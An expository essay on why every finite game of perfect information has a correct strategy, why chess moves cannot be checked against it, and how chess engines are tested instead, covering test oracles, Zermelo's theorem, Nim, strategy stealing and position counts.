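# Correct play in board games: why it exists, why it cannot be checked, and how game-playing programs are tested instead

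## The problem of testing a program that plays chess

Correct play in a board game is play that never gives away a result the player could have forced. In games such as chess, checkers and Go, every position has a definite result under perfect play: a win for one side or, where the rules allow it, a draw. A move either preserves that result or worsens it for the player who makes it. For some smaller games, people have used computers to work out which moves preserve the result. In chess, they have done this only for positions with a few pieces left. Testers ordinarily judge a program by comparing what it did with what it should have done, but they cannot make that comparison for most chess positions.

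A sorting program is about the easiest kind of program to test. If the input is the list 5, 2, 9, 2, the output must be in ascending order and must contain the same numbers, each as often as before. People tend to forget the second condition, but without it a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Both conditions are quick to check, even for a million entries, and the tester doesn't need a sorted copy of the list beforehand. In a programming assignment at Brown University, students write such a checker for programs that sort people by age. Two people of the same age may come out in either order, so the checker has to accept several outputs and reject all others.

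Suppose instead that a chess program receives a position from the middle of a game and answers with a move, say knight takes pawn. That move is also either right or wrong, depending on whether the player can still force the best result they could have forced before it. But the tester cannot look up the answer, and nobody knows a pair of conditions that would quickly separate right moves from wrong ones.

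If one grandmaster holds that a chess move keeps the draw and another holds that it loses, one of them is mistaken, even if nobody ever finds out which. Marking an essay is hard for a different reason, because there may be no correct grade. If one teacher gives an essay a B and another gives it a D, both may have read it carefully, and people disagree about whether either has missed a fact about the grade. Partridge and Wilks took the sceptical side for language in general in their 1986 paper, *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* They thought it misguided to impose a yes-or-no verdict even on the meaning of a sentence, since a given context more likely allows a set of more or less adequate meanings, and they proposed judging language programs by adequacy rather than correctness. A teacher who marks to a detailed scheme might reply that the scheme settles the grade,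 but somebody would then have to defend the scheme.

### Games and engines

Chess is a two-player game of perfect information without chance. The players take turns, both can see everything that has happened so far, and there are no dice or shuffled cards. Backgammon uses dice and poker players hide their cards, so neither game fits this description.

A position is everything about the state of a game that bears on what may happen next, which is more than a photograph of the board would show. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the paper in which the founder of information theory laid out how a computer could play the game, listed five items:

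- where the pieces stand;
- which side has the move;
- whether the kings and rooks have moved, since this affects the right to castle;
- the last move, since one kind of pawn capture is legal only immediately after the move that allows it;
- how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because of the rule that makes a game a draw after fifty.

For simplicity, he left out the rule about repeating a position three times. Two boards that look identical can be different positions with different correct moves.

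A position's game tree contains every way play could continue from it, with a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and finished games at the tips. The game value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there. A correct move keeps the game value, and a position may have several. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every position a player may face, whether or not those moves are good. Shannon's first examples were to number the legal moves and play the first on the list, or to pick one at random, and he called both extremely poor.

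An engine is a program that plays a board game, so it is a strategy in this sense, however it works internally. Shannon's design had two main parts, a search and an evaluation, and most chess engines still have both. The search explores the game tree but cannot reach the end of the game from most positions, so it stops at some depth. The evaluation then assigns the position reached a number that estimates which side is better off. Shannon's sample evaluation gave each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted Black's total from White's. He described the smaller coefficients as his own rough estimate.

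The engine then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had AI coding agents write chess engines in seventeen programming languages. The standard engine they describe is recognisably of this kind, with a component that generates the legal moves and several devices for cutting the search short.

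A chess engine's evaluation of a position is an estimate, not the position's game value. Shannon pointed out that an exact evaluation would have only three possible values, for won, drawn and lost, whereas his formula produced a more or less continuous range. A score of +0.7 for White doesn't show whether White can force a win or Black can hold the draw. Engines still play extremely well using such estimates. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gave one setting of Stockfish 17, a leading free engine, an assumed Elo rating of 3000. Elo ratings measure playing strength, inferred from game results. Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, was rated 2839 in September 2025.

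### Test oracles and non-testable programs

Whatever a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is right, software engineers call a test oracle. The term first appeared in work by William Howden in 1978, according to Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field. They define a test oracle as a partial function. Its input is a record of what the tester did to the program and what the program did in response, and its output is true or false, or for some records nothing at all. Behind every actual oracle they place an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know in any but the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right by the ground truth:

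$$D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$$

where $D$ is the oracle, $G$ the ground truth and $a$ the record. It is complete if the arrow also runs the other way, so that it accepts everything that is right.

The two-part check on sorting is both sound and complete. Without its second condition, it would still accept every right output, but it would no longer be sound because it would also accept the empty list. A check that a chess move is legal has the same defect when a tester uses it to check for correct play, because it accepts every correct move but also many moves that lose.

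In writing on AI safety, "oracle" instead means an AI system that only answers questions or gives advice, as in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). Some researchers also use the word for a strong engine that stands in for the right answer. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which trained neural networks on Stockfish's scores, calls Stockfish its oracle. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move and kept stored results from one move to the next. Unlike game values, its scores therefore depended on the order in which it examined the moves, and were less accurate for the earlier ones.

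Testers long assumed that an oracle would be available. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, describes the older doctrine, which defined a test as a comparison with a known result, and credits the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker with refuting it. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if one exists in theory but takes extraordinary effort to apply. According to the essay, practitioners paid little attention until Doug Hoffman took up the problem at a conference in 1998. People still test programs that are non-testable in this sense, and they can often reject an answer without knowing the right one. If a program multiplies 1.465732 by 2.74312 and prints 7,000,000, the answer is obviously wrong even if you don't know the exact product. A chess move that gives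 away a queen for nothing in a level position is about as easy to reject, but most moves a decent engine makes are harder to judge.

Yoo's *Non-testable Programs and Metamorphic Testing* restates Weyuker's three types of non-testable programs for students. Some programs are written to find an answer that nobody has yet. Others produce so much output that checking all of it is impractical. With the third type, the testers misunderstand what the program should do, so they pass bad output or fail good output without noticing. Yoo's running example is the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent fifteen years calculating 707 decimal places and finished in 1874. Only the first 527 were right, and nobody noticed the error until 1946.

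A chess engine, like a program that calculates pi, exists to find an unknown answer. Shannon remarked that chess would lose most of its interest as a game if people had a practical method for telling won positions from drawn and lost ones. Yoo puts much of machine learning in the same category and asks what the "correct" way to play a video game would be. For many video games, that question may have no exact answer until somebody chooses a goal. Chess does have an exact answer, and an oracle could find it by following every branch of the game tree to its end and working back. But Shannon estimated that a machine examining a million lines of play a second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to settle the first move. Chess is therefore non-testable in Weyuker's sense because an oracle would take too much computation, though one is possible in principle. If Partridge and Wilks's scepticism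 also applies to essays, no oracle exists for them.

Only part of a chess engine is non-testable, though. In 2004 a programmer named James Murphy asked an internet forum how to show that his chess program was correct. His post, *Testing the correctness of a chess program*, listed three properties: pieces move and capture only as the rules allow, a player in check has to get out of it, and the program recognises checkmate and stalemate. All three concern the rules, and testers can check them exactly. Perft is the most exacting of the rule checks that Acher and Jézéquel describe. The program counts every line of play to a fixed depth (20 after White's first move, 400 after Black's reply), and the tester compares the totals with published ones. A faulty castling rule usually produces a wrong count. Acher and Jézéquel also list checking whether the records of whole games are valid chess, and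 using the Elo rating to grade an engine's strength over many games. Testers cannot use any of these methods to decide whether a particular legal move was correct.

Shannon wrote that a machine that plays legal chess is trivial and one that plays perfect chess is quite impractical; he wanted a machine that plays skilfully. Testers have an exact and usable oracle for legal play, but the exact oracle for perfect play is one that nobody can run. People build engines to play skilfully, which lies somewhere between the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) treats the scoring of chess positions as an instance of the oracle problem and uses consistency checks, which test whether a program's answers to related positions fit together. An older and more familiar approach is to have a good chess player judge the program's play.

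### The argument for expert judgement

The case for that response fits in four lines, of which the last is the conclusion:

1. Every position has a correct value, so every move is either correct or a mistake.
2. For most positions nobody knows a feasible way to compute that value.
3. A test needs a right answer that the tester knows.
4. Therefore testers must judge game-playing programs against the judgement of experts.

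Shannon wrote that any chess position is won for White, drawn, or won for Black. He described this as "of the nature of an existence theorem", since no one knew a practical method for telling which of the three a given position was.

The third premise is standard advice to testers. O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, an extract from the textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, states as its first principle that a test case consists of the input and a precise description of the correct output. Testers who have not written down the correct output in advance can easily mistake a plausible wrong answer for it, because some part of them wants the program to succeed. This warning is especially relevant to chess because a strong engine's moves nearly always look plausible.

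The conclusion depends on a further assumption, that a person can supply the right answer when computation cannot. Barr and colleagues describe the human as the final source of oracle information when no automated technique is adequate, someone who may know informal expectations and norms of a field that no specification records. Shannon came close to the same idea when he imagined a dictionary that listed the correct move for every chess position. He suggested that the entries could come from exhaustive calculation or from a chess master. He also held that stronger players make better evaluations. On this view, a master who looks at an engine's move and calls it a blunder is checking the engine, much as the two quick conditions check a sorting program.

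## Correct play and why every finite game has it

The case for expert judgement assumes that every position has a correct value. For chess and similar finite games, this assumption is a theorem. Its proof is short and contains a procedure for finding the value.

### Game value and backward induction

Score a win for White as +1, a draw as 0 and a win for Black as −1, so that White wants a high final score and Black wants a low one. The game value $V(p)$ of a position $p$ is then

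$$
V(p)=\begin{cases}
\text{the final score} & \text{if the game is over at } p\\
\max_m V(p_m) & \text{if White is to move}\\
\min_m V(p_m) & \text{if Black is to move}
\end{cases}
$$

where $p_m$ is the position after the legal move $m$. The definition looks circular, since it gives the value of one position in terms of the values of others. But those other positions are always one move nearer the end, so if the game has to end, the chain of definitions ends too.

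We can prove that every position has a value by induction on the largest number of moves that could still follow. If that number is zero, the game is over and the rules give the result. If every position with at most $n$ moves to come has a value, then so does any position with at most $n+1$. Each legal move from it leads to a position with at most $n$ to come, which already has a value, and the best of these values for the player to move is the value of the position. Repeating this step covers every position, including the first. This reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning is called backward induction.

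White can also guarantee at least $V(p)$ by always moving to a position with the highest value available, and Black can hold White to at most $V(p)$ by always choosing the lowest. Shannon imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellects. They draw for colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then one resigns or they agree to a draw.

A correct move is one for which $V(p_m)=V(p)$. At least one always exists, because the value of a position is the value of its best option. A move can't improve the value for the player who makes it, and a move that makes it worse for that player is a mistake. If the starting position of chess is a draw, for example, then the loser of any game made at least one mistake. A player in a lost position can't make a mistake in this sense, because every legal move keeps the loss, even one that allows checkmate on the next turn.

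The proof assumes that the game has a limited length, that it involves no chance, and that both players can see everything. Backgammon has dice, so the value of a position becomes an average over the possible rolls, and a player who never makes a mistake can still lose. Hidden information is a bigger problem because it can leave a player with no single correct choice. In rock, paper, scissors, neither player sees the other's choice in time to answer it, and every hand loses to some other hand, so you do best to choose at random.

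A different proof does without working backwards. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, start by writing out in full what it means that White can force a win:

$$\exists w_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists w_2\,\forall b_2\,\cdots\;:\;\text{White wins}$$

In words, there is a first move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move for White, and so on until White wins. In logic, you deny such a statement by swapping every "there is" with "for every" and denying the end:

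$$\forall w_1\,\exists b_1\,\forall w_2\,\exists b_2\,\cdots\;:\;\text{White does not win}$$

Now Black has an answer to every White move and at least draws. One of the two lines must be true, though the swap doesn't show which. The same holds with the colours exchanged, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw. Amir and Evstigneev's theorem covers any two-player game with alternating moves and a fixed number of stages, even if players have infinitely many moves to choose from.

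### How the drawing rules keep chess finite

Without a rule to stop them, two chess players could move their knights back and forth forever. Under Article 9 of the International Chess Federation (FIDE) laws, a player may claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Even if neither player makes a claim, the game ends in a draw once a position has appeared five times, or once each side has made seventy-five moves without a capture or a pawn move, unless the last of those moves was checkmate.

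These limits roughly bound the length of a game. MacQuarrie, in *Mathematics and Chess*, counts at most six moves for each of the sixteen pawns and at most thirty captures, so at most 126 moves can reset the fifty-move count. If the players use all fifty moves before each reset and after the last, the game has 126 × 50 + 50 = 6,350 moves, which is also Shannon's figure. This assumes that a player claims the draw as soon as possible. With the automatic limit of seventy-five, the same arithmetic gives 9,525 moves.

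An older rule, which made a game a draw only when the players had gone through the same sequence of moves three times in a row, would have allowed endless games. *Alan Turing and the Origins of Complexity* (2011) credits Max Euwe, a mathematician and later world champion, with showing this in 1929, while MacQuarrie credits Marston Morse in 1938. Both men used a sequence of two symbols that begins 0110100110010110 and goes on forever without any block appearing three times in succession. If 0 and 1 stand for two suitable manoeuvres that bring the pieces back to where they were, the players can follow the sequence forever without triggering the rule.

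The repetition rule makes a position awkward to define, because what may happen next depends on what has happened before. Shannon's definition ignores the rule. Seven (2026) proved in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that ignoring it does not change the value of chess, because a player who can force a win without the repetition rules can also force one without ever repeating a position.

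Seven's proof treats the arrangement on the board separately from the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. For an arrangement that a player can win from, let $H$ be the highest count at which the player can still win. A lower count never hurts the winning side, because it leaves more time. Suppose the player always chooses a move that would still win if the count were $H$. After a move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move, the count would be $H+1$ and the player could still win, so the new arrangement has a higher $H$ than the old one. A sequence of moves that returned to its starting arrangement could not contain a capture or a pawn move, so that arrangement's $H$ would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. The argument works for any fixed limit in place of fifty, but according to Seven, changing the limit might still change the value of chess.

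### A game with counters, and Nim

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. *Fun with Combinatorial Games* (Wagner, 2018) sets this game, with a pile of 21 counters, for a mathematics circle, using material adapted from Ferguson's textbook *Game Theory*. The game is small enough to work out by hand.

If the pile is empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. With one, two or three counters, the player to move wins by taking them all. With four, the player has to leave one, two or three, and the opponent wins by taking the rest. A pile of four is therefore lost for the player to move, so a player facing five, six or seven can win by leaving four.

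| Counters in the pile | Piles the player can leave | Result for the player to move | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | loss | none |
| 1 | 0 | win | take 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | win | take 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | win | take 3 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | loss | any |
| 5 | 4, 3, 2 | win | take 1 |
| 6 | 5, 4, 3 | win | take 2 |
| 7 | 6, 5, 4 | win | take 3 |
| 8 | 7, 6, 5 | loss | any |

Each line follows from the lines above it, and the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of four. This pattern continues forever because you can reach a multiple of four from any number except another multiple of four by taking one, two or three counters. So with 21 counters, the first player wins by taking one, then taking $4-k$ counters whenever the second player takes $k$.

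You can apply this rule without filling in the table again. If a player takes two counters from a pile of 1,000,003, you divide 1,000,003 by four, find a remainder of three, and conclude that the player should have taken three.

Nim is a more complex game, but the rule for who wins is almost as simple. There are several piles of counters, a move takes any number of counters from a single pile, and again whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton's *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901) gives the rule. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones and wins otherwise. Equivalently, the player to move loses exactly when the exclusive-or (written $\oplus$) of all the pile sizes is zero.

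Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

$$
\begin{array}{rccc}
3 = & 0 & 1 & 1\\
4 = & 1 & 0 & 0\\
5 = & 1 & 0 & 1\\ \hline
3\oplus4\oplus5 = & 0 & 1 & 0
\end{array}
$$

The middle column has a single 1, so the player to move wins. To make every column even, the player has to change the middle digit of one pile and leave the other digits alone. Changing it in the pile of 3 gives 001, so the player takes two counters and leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5. Changing it in the pile of 4 or 5 would make that pile bigger, which the rules forbid. Taking two from the pile of 3 is therefore the only correct move.

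The same idea proves the rule in general. If all the columns are even, any move changes at least one digit in one pile, and the column with that digit becomes odd. If some columns are odd, find the leftmost of them and pick a pile with a one in that column. Changing that pile's digits in all the odd columns makes every column even. It also makes the pile smaller, since the leftmost digit to change goes from one to zero. The player in the winning position can therefore always leave every column even, and the columns are also even when the table is empty and the game ends.

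Bouton's rule is a tractable formal criterion. It decides every move in every position without any judgement about who stands better, and applying it takes little computation. Three piles of up to a million counters allow about $10^{18}$ positions, which backward induction would have to label one by one, whereas Bouton's rule only requires comparing three numbers of twenty binary digits each. Shannon mentions the Nimotron, a machine that Westinghouse exhibited at the New York World's Fair, which played Nim perfectly in this way. He thought that chess would probably never have such a simple and exact rule, because the rules of chess are so arbitrary and complicated.

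### Zermelo, König and Kalmár

The result that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician best known for his work on set theory. He published his paper on chess in 1913. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated it into English and compared it with later authors' interpretations.

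Zermelo asked whether the value of a position and the best move in it could be defined "in a mathematically-objective manner", without psychological notions such as a perfect player. He assumed a finite number of positions but no rule to stop the game, and counted an endless game as a draw. For a position $q$, he defined a set $U(q)$ of continuations that all end in a win for White within a certain number of moves and that together cover every move Black could make along the way. If $U(q)$ is not empty, White can force a win. He defined a second set, $V(q)$, in the same way for continuations in which White puts off defeat forever. If $U(q)$ is empty and $V(q)$ is not, White can force a draw but not a win. If both are empty, Black can force a win.

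Zermelo's idea of correct play was stricter than keeping the game value. A winning player also had to win as fast as possible, and a losing player had to hold out as long as possible. He had good reason for this, because in a game without a stopping rule a player could keep a won position forever without winning. In modern chess, the fifty-move rule removes this difficulty if the move count is treated as part of the position. A player who delays too long eventually makes a move that turns the win into a draw, which is a mistake even by the standard of keeping the game value.

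Zermelo's main interest, according to Schwalbe and Walker, was how long a forced win could take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. Otherwise, he argued, some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as he did the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that Black need not give the same replies the first time. König also objected that the argument fails when it is Black's turn in the repeated position. Schwalbe and Walker reject that objection because Zermelo counted positions as different when different players had the move.

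Zermelo supplied a new proof, which König printed as an appendix. König proved a more general result, which John von Neumann had conjectured. It covers, for example, a version of chess on an infinite board, with infinitely many positions but only finitely many legal moves in each. If White can force a win from some position, there is a fixed number of moves within which White can do it, however Black defends.

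A year later, another Hungarian, László Kalmár, returned to Zermelo's original idea and made it work. He described the positions from which a player can force a win as the smallest collection that satisfies two rules. A position belongs to the collection if it is the player's turn and some move leads into the collection, or if it is the opponent's turn and every move does. He then showed that the positions from which the player can win without repetition also satisfy these rules, so they must include all the winning positions. His proof needs no limit on the number of positions or moves. He also stated the three-way result in full and added that a winning or drawing strategy need depend only on the current position, not on how the game reached it.

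A position in Kalmár's sense must include everything that affects the rest of the game, such as the fifty-move count. Seven's theorem is needed because two of Kalmár's positions that differ only in that count are the same position under the repetition rule, which ignores it.

The three-way result also holds for endless chess, where backward induction has no last move to start from. A reader commenting on the political scientist Henry Farrell's blog post *Trembling hands* (2004) relayed a proof that the economist Christian Ewerhart had adapted from Kalmár. Suppose White cannot force a win from the current position. Then whatever White plays, Black has a reply after which White still cannot force a win, since otherwise White could have forced one already. If Black keeps choosing such replies, the game either goes on forever, which is a draw, or ends without a win for White.

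Textbooks have often described Zermelo's paper wrongly. Ken Binmore wrote in 1992 that Zermelo used backward induction to analyse chess, but Zermelo did not use that method. Schwalbe and Walker trace the first proof by backward induction to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944, and the first link between Zermelo and the method to Harold Kuhn in 1953. A history of game theory by Mary Ann and Robert Dimand credits Zermelo with proving that the first player cannot lose. Zermelo did not prove this, and his analysis leaves open the possibility that Black can force a win from the start of the game.

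Some people who read the correction went too far and denied that Zermelo had proved the three-way result at all. Farrell first wrote this, but conceded after his readers pointed to the second-last paragraph of Zermelo's paper, where the three cases appear. MacQuarrie also denies that Zermelo proved the result. Schwalbe and Walker take the milder view that it comes close to what Zermelo did but covers only a minor part of his paper. Zermelo left open which case applies to the starting position of chess, and remarked that with an exact answer chess would lose its character as a game.

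### Strategy stealing

For some games, people know which player can force a win from the start but not how. In Chomp, two players eat a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-left square is poisonous. On each turn, a player picks a square and eats every remaining square that is in the same row or lower and in the same column or further right. Whoever eats the poisonous square loses. Because the bar shrinks with every bite and there are no draws, one of the players can force a win.

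On any bar with more than one square, the first player can force a win. Suppose the first player opens with the smallest possible bite, the bottom-right corner alone. If that move wins, the first player has a winning opening. If it does not, the second player has a winning reply. Any reply would also have taken the corner if the corner had still been there, so the first player could have opened with that same bite and left exactly the same bar. A winning opening move therefore exists in both cases, but the argument does not identify it.

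On a square bar, the winning move is easy to find. The first player eats everything except the top row and the left column, leaving two arms of equal length. After that, the first player copies each of the opponent's bites on the other arm. The blogger derangedmathematician notes in *On Nonconstructive Proofs that there is a Solution* that people also know how to win in a few special cases and on bars small enough for a computer to search. A 19-by-75 bar allows about $10^{20}$ positions, and searching them all would take thousands of years.

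A similar argument, which John Nash gave in 1952, shows that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex. Red and Blue take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue the left side to the right. A full board always contains exactly one such connection, so there are no draws. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. If that strategy required colouring a hexagon the first player had already coloured, the first player could colour any empty one instead. An extra hexagon never hurts the player who owns it, so the first player would win too, but both players can't win. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

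Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether such proofs fail to produce a move only by bad luck. They studied two families of games, one containing Chomp and the other Hex. In both families, finding a winning or otherwise optimal first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of those problems have no fast solution.

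Their proof for the Chomp family is short. In these games the players take items from a collection in which some items lie below others. Taking an item also removes everything below it, and a player with nothing left to take loses. Suppose you add one new item below all the others in a game whose winner you don't know. By strategy stealing, the first player wins the enlarged game. Taking only the new item leaves the opponent to move first in the original game, so it is a winning move exactly when the original game is lost for whoever starts. In that case it is also the only winning move, because any other first move removes the new item too and leaves a position that the starter could have reached in the original game, where every first move loses. A quick way to find winning moves in enlarged games would therefore also be a quick way to tell who wins the original ones, which Daniel Grier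 had already proved to be PSPACE-hard. The result doesn't rule out a quick rule for Chomp or Hex themselves.

Bodwin and Grossman also describe a way to turn any game into one where strategy stealing works but is useless. Before play begins, the first player chooses which side to take. In chess with this rule, the first player can guarantee at least a draw by choosing White if White can force a win and Black if Black can. But to know which colour to choose, the player would have to know something about the value of chess itself.

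Shannon gave a variant of chess, closer to the real game, in which players may pass instead of moving. White can at least draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move there, White makes it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image. White had no winning move in it, so Black has none either and can at best draw. The fifty-move count is now one higher than it was for White, but Shannon says in a footnote that this does not affect the argument. Seven's observation about the count explains why, since if Black could win at the higher count, White could have won at the lower one.

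The argument fails for real chess because White has to move. In Hex an extra turn can only help, but chess has many endgame positions, called zugzwang, in which whoever has to move would rather not. Nobody has proved that the starting position isn't one of these, with every White move losing, though most chess players would be surprised if it were. Shannon took the games of masters as evidence, though they are not proof, that chess is a draw. He cited the world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine, in which 25 of the 34 games were drawn.

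### Existence, procedure and knowledge

People who say that a game has a correct strategy may mean that one exists, that some procedure would find it, or that somebody knows it. All three are true of the counter-taking game and Nim. In chess and in Chomp on a large bar, a correct strategy exists and backward induction would find it, but nobody knows it because backward induction would take far too long.

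Chess therefore has a formal criterion of correct play, but not a tractable one. Strategy stealing provides less, since it gives the value of the starting position but doesn't show which moves are correct. It can still rule some moves out. A reader of derangedmathematician's post points out that in Chomp, leaving your opponent a full rectangle of more than one square loses, because your opponent then has the first move in a smaller game of Chomp and can win it. As a test oracle for moves from a won position, this check is complete but not sound, since it accepts every winning move but also many mistakes.

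Someone can also know a correct strategy without being able to tell whether other people's moves are correct. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played a king and rook against a king and forced checkmate whatever its opponent did. Its rules produced one satisfactory move in each position. A player who chooses a different move hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since there may be several ways to win.

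Bodwin and Grossman give an example of a game with a winning strategy that fits in a sentence but is of no practical use to the player who has it. Player 1 announces a circuit, a fixed calculation that turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. Player 2 wins by naming a string that produces a 1. If Player 2 fails, Player 1 must name such a string, and if Player 1 also fails, Player 2 wins. Player 2 can always win in principle by naming such a string if one exists, because if none exists, Player 1 cannot name one either. But Player 1 can pick a secret string, put it through a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and announce a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when a string gives the same result. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, Player 2 will not find a suitable string in any feasible time. Player 1 then names the secret string and wins, although Player 2 would have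 won with correct play.

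## Tractability and why chess and Go lack a usable test of correct play

Backward induction would decide every move in chess if anyone could carry it out. Shannon estimated the work required by counting lines of play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found an average of about 30 legal moves per position in master games, so one move by each side allows roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves on each side before a player resigns, which gives $(10^3)^{40}=10^{120}$ lines from the starting position. Shannon thought this figure was conservative because the machine would have to calculate past resignation to checkmate.

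Shannon's estimate of $10^{90}$ years assumed one line per microsecond. Hsu's lecture slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2025), repeat the calculation for up to 100,000 modern processors working at once. Together they would be about $10^8$ times faster but would still need $10^{82}$ years.

### Counting positions instead of games

Many lines of play lead to the same position. White can move a pawn and then a knight, or the knight and then the pawn, and the board often looks the same afterwards. Shannon's alternative, the dictionary of correct moves, needs only one entry per position, however many games pass through it. He put the number of entries at around

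$$\frac{64!}{32!\,(8!)^2\,(2!)^6}\approx 10^{43}$$

This is the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares when identical pieces are interchangeable. It includes impossible arrangements, such as pawns on the first rank, and leaves out every position after the first capture.

In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp got a better estimate by sampling positions at random from a list that contains all the legal ones and many illegal ones. For each one sampled, he and his helpers, chiefly Peter Österlund with his program Texel, either found a game that leads to it or proved that no game does. *On the number of chess positions*, which he posted as johntromp, reports that 56,011 of the first million sampled positions were legal. After a small correction for positions listed more than once, the estimate was $(4.79\pm0.04)\times10^{44}$, with 95% confidence.

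Suppose a computer could deal with $10^{18}$ positions a second. That is generous, since the fastest supercomputers carry out roughly that many single arithmetic operations a second. It would need

$$\frac{4.8\times10^{44}}{10^{18}}=4.8\times10^{26}\text{ seconds}\approx1.5\times10^{19}\text{ years}$$

or about a billion times the age of the universe. Storing only "win", "draw" or "loss" for each position, at two bits apiece, would fill about $10^{32}$ one-terabyte disks.

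Nearly all of these positions contain promoted pieces, often in combinations that would not arise in sensible play. Gourion proved that fewer than $4\times10^{37}$ arrangements of the pieces are possible without promotion. The same computer would still need about a trillion years for those, and a dictionary without promotions would not help in the many endgames where one side is trying to promote a pawn.

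In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more of the grid than the other. Go has far more legal positions than chess. Tromp also led the exact count of them, which is about $2.1\times10^{170}$.

### Searching less than the whole tree

A search can ignore most of the game tree and still find the right answer. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. Suppose a program has found the move worth +1 and is examining the next one. If the first Black reply it tries gives −7, it can stop looking at that White move, because other replies could only lower the move's value and White already has a better option. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the result of the search.

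How much it saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to try the best move first, then in a tree with $b$ moves at every turn and $d$ turns it has to examine only

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

lines instead of $b^d$. In Shannon's example, that means five lines instead of nine.

The formula counts the lines needed for two proofs. The first shows that White can get at least a certain result. It has to include only one good move at each of White's turns but every possible Black reply, so only Black's turns multiply the number of lines, giving about $b^{d/2}$. The second shows that White can get no more than that result, and it works the same way with the colours exchanged. The two proofs share one line, so the formula subtracts one.

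For Shannon's $10^{120}$ lines, the best case is therefore about $2\times10^{60}$. A machine that examined a million lines a second would still need more than $10^{46}$ years. No program can always try the best move first, because finding that move is the purpose of the search. Engines estimate the order from their evaluations. A poor estimate slows the search but doesn't change the answer. Most engines also skip or shorten the search of moves that merely look poor, which saves more time but no longer guarantees a correct answer.

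If White can force a win from the start, a proof needs a strategy only for White, with one move at each turn and an answer to every Black reply. The win might also take far fewer than Shannon's 40 moves, a figure based on how long masters play before resigning, not on how long a forced win would take. If chess is a draw, as most players believe, a proof needs a strategy for each side.

A proof can also treat each position once, however many lines lead to it. If the square-root saving also applied to positions, the proof would contain about $2\times10^{22}$ of them, which the imaginary computer above could go through in about six hours. No theorem guarantees such a saving, and somebody would have to find the right strategy before a computer could check it. But $10^{120}$ doesn't show that solving chess is infeasible, because nobody knows how small the smallest proof is.

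### Boards of any size

Fraenkel (2006) gave another reason to distrust arguments from size. A game of Nim with moderately large piles has more possible moves than chess, but Bouton's short rule plays it perfectly. Fraenkel asked whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has noticed, and judged this "rather unlikely", mainly because of a theorem he and David Lichtenstein published in 1981.

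The theorem concerns chess on a board of $n$ by $n$ squares, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. Complexity theorists ask how quickly the work needed to solve a problem increases with $n$. If it increases no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$, the problem is in the class P, and they regard it as tractable. If it increases exponentially, like $2^n$, even a small increase in $n$ can make the problem impractical to solve. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position on an $n$-by-$n$ board takes exponential time.

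A computer can solve $n$-by-$n$ chess in exponential time. Each square is empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, so there are at most $13^{n^2}$ arrangements, and the computer can label them all by working backwards from the checkmates. To show that no method is much faster, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that imitate a game about logical formulas. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had already proved that this game is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. A fast method for $n$-by-$n$ chess would therefore give a fast method for all those problems, which together form the class EXP.

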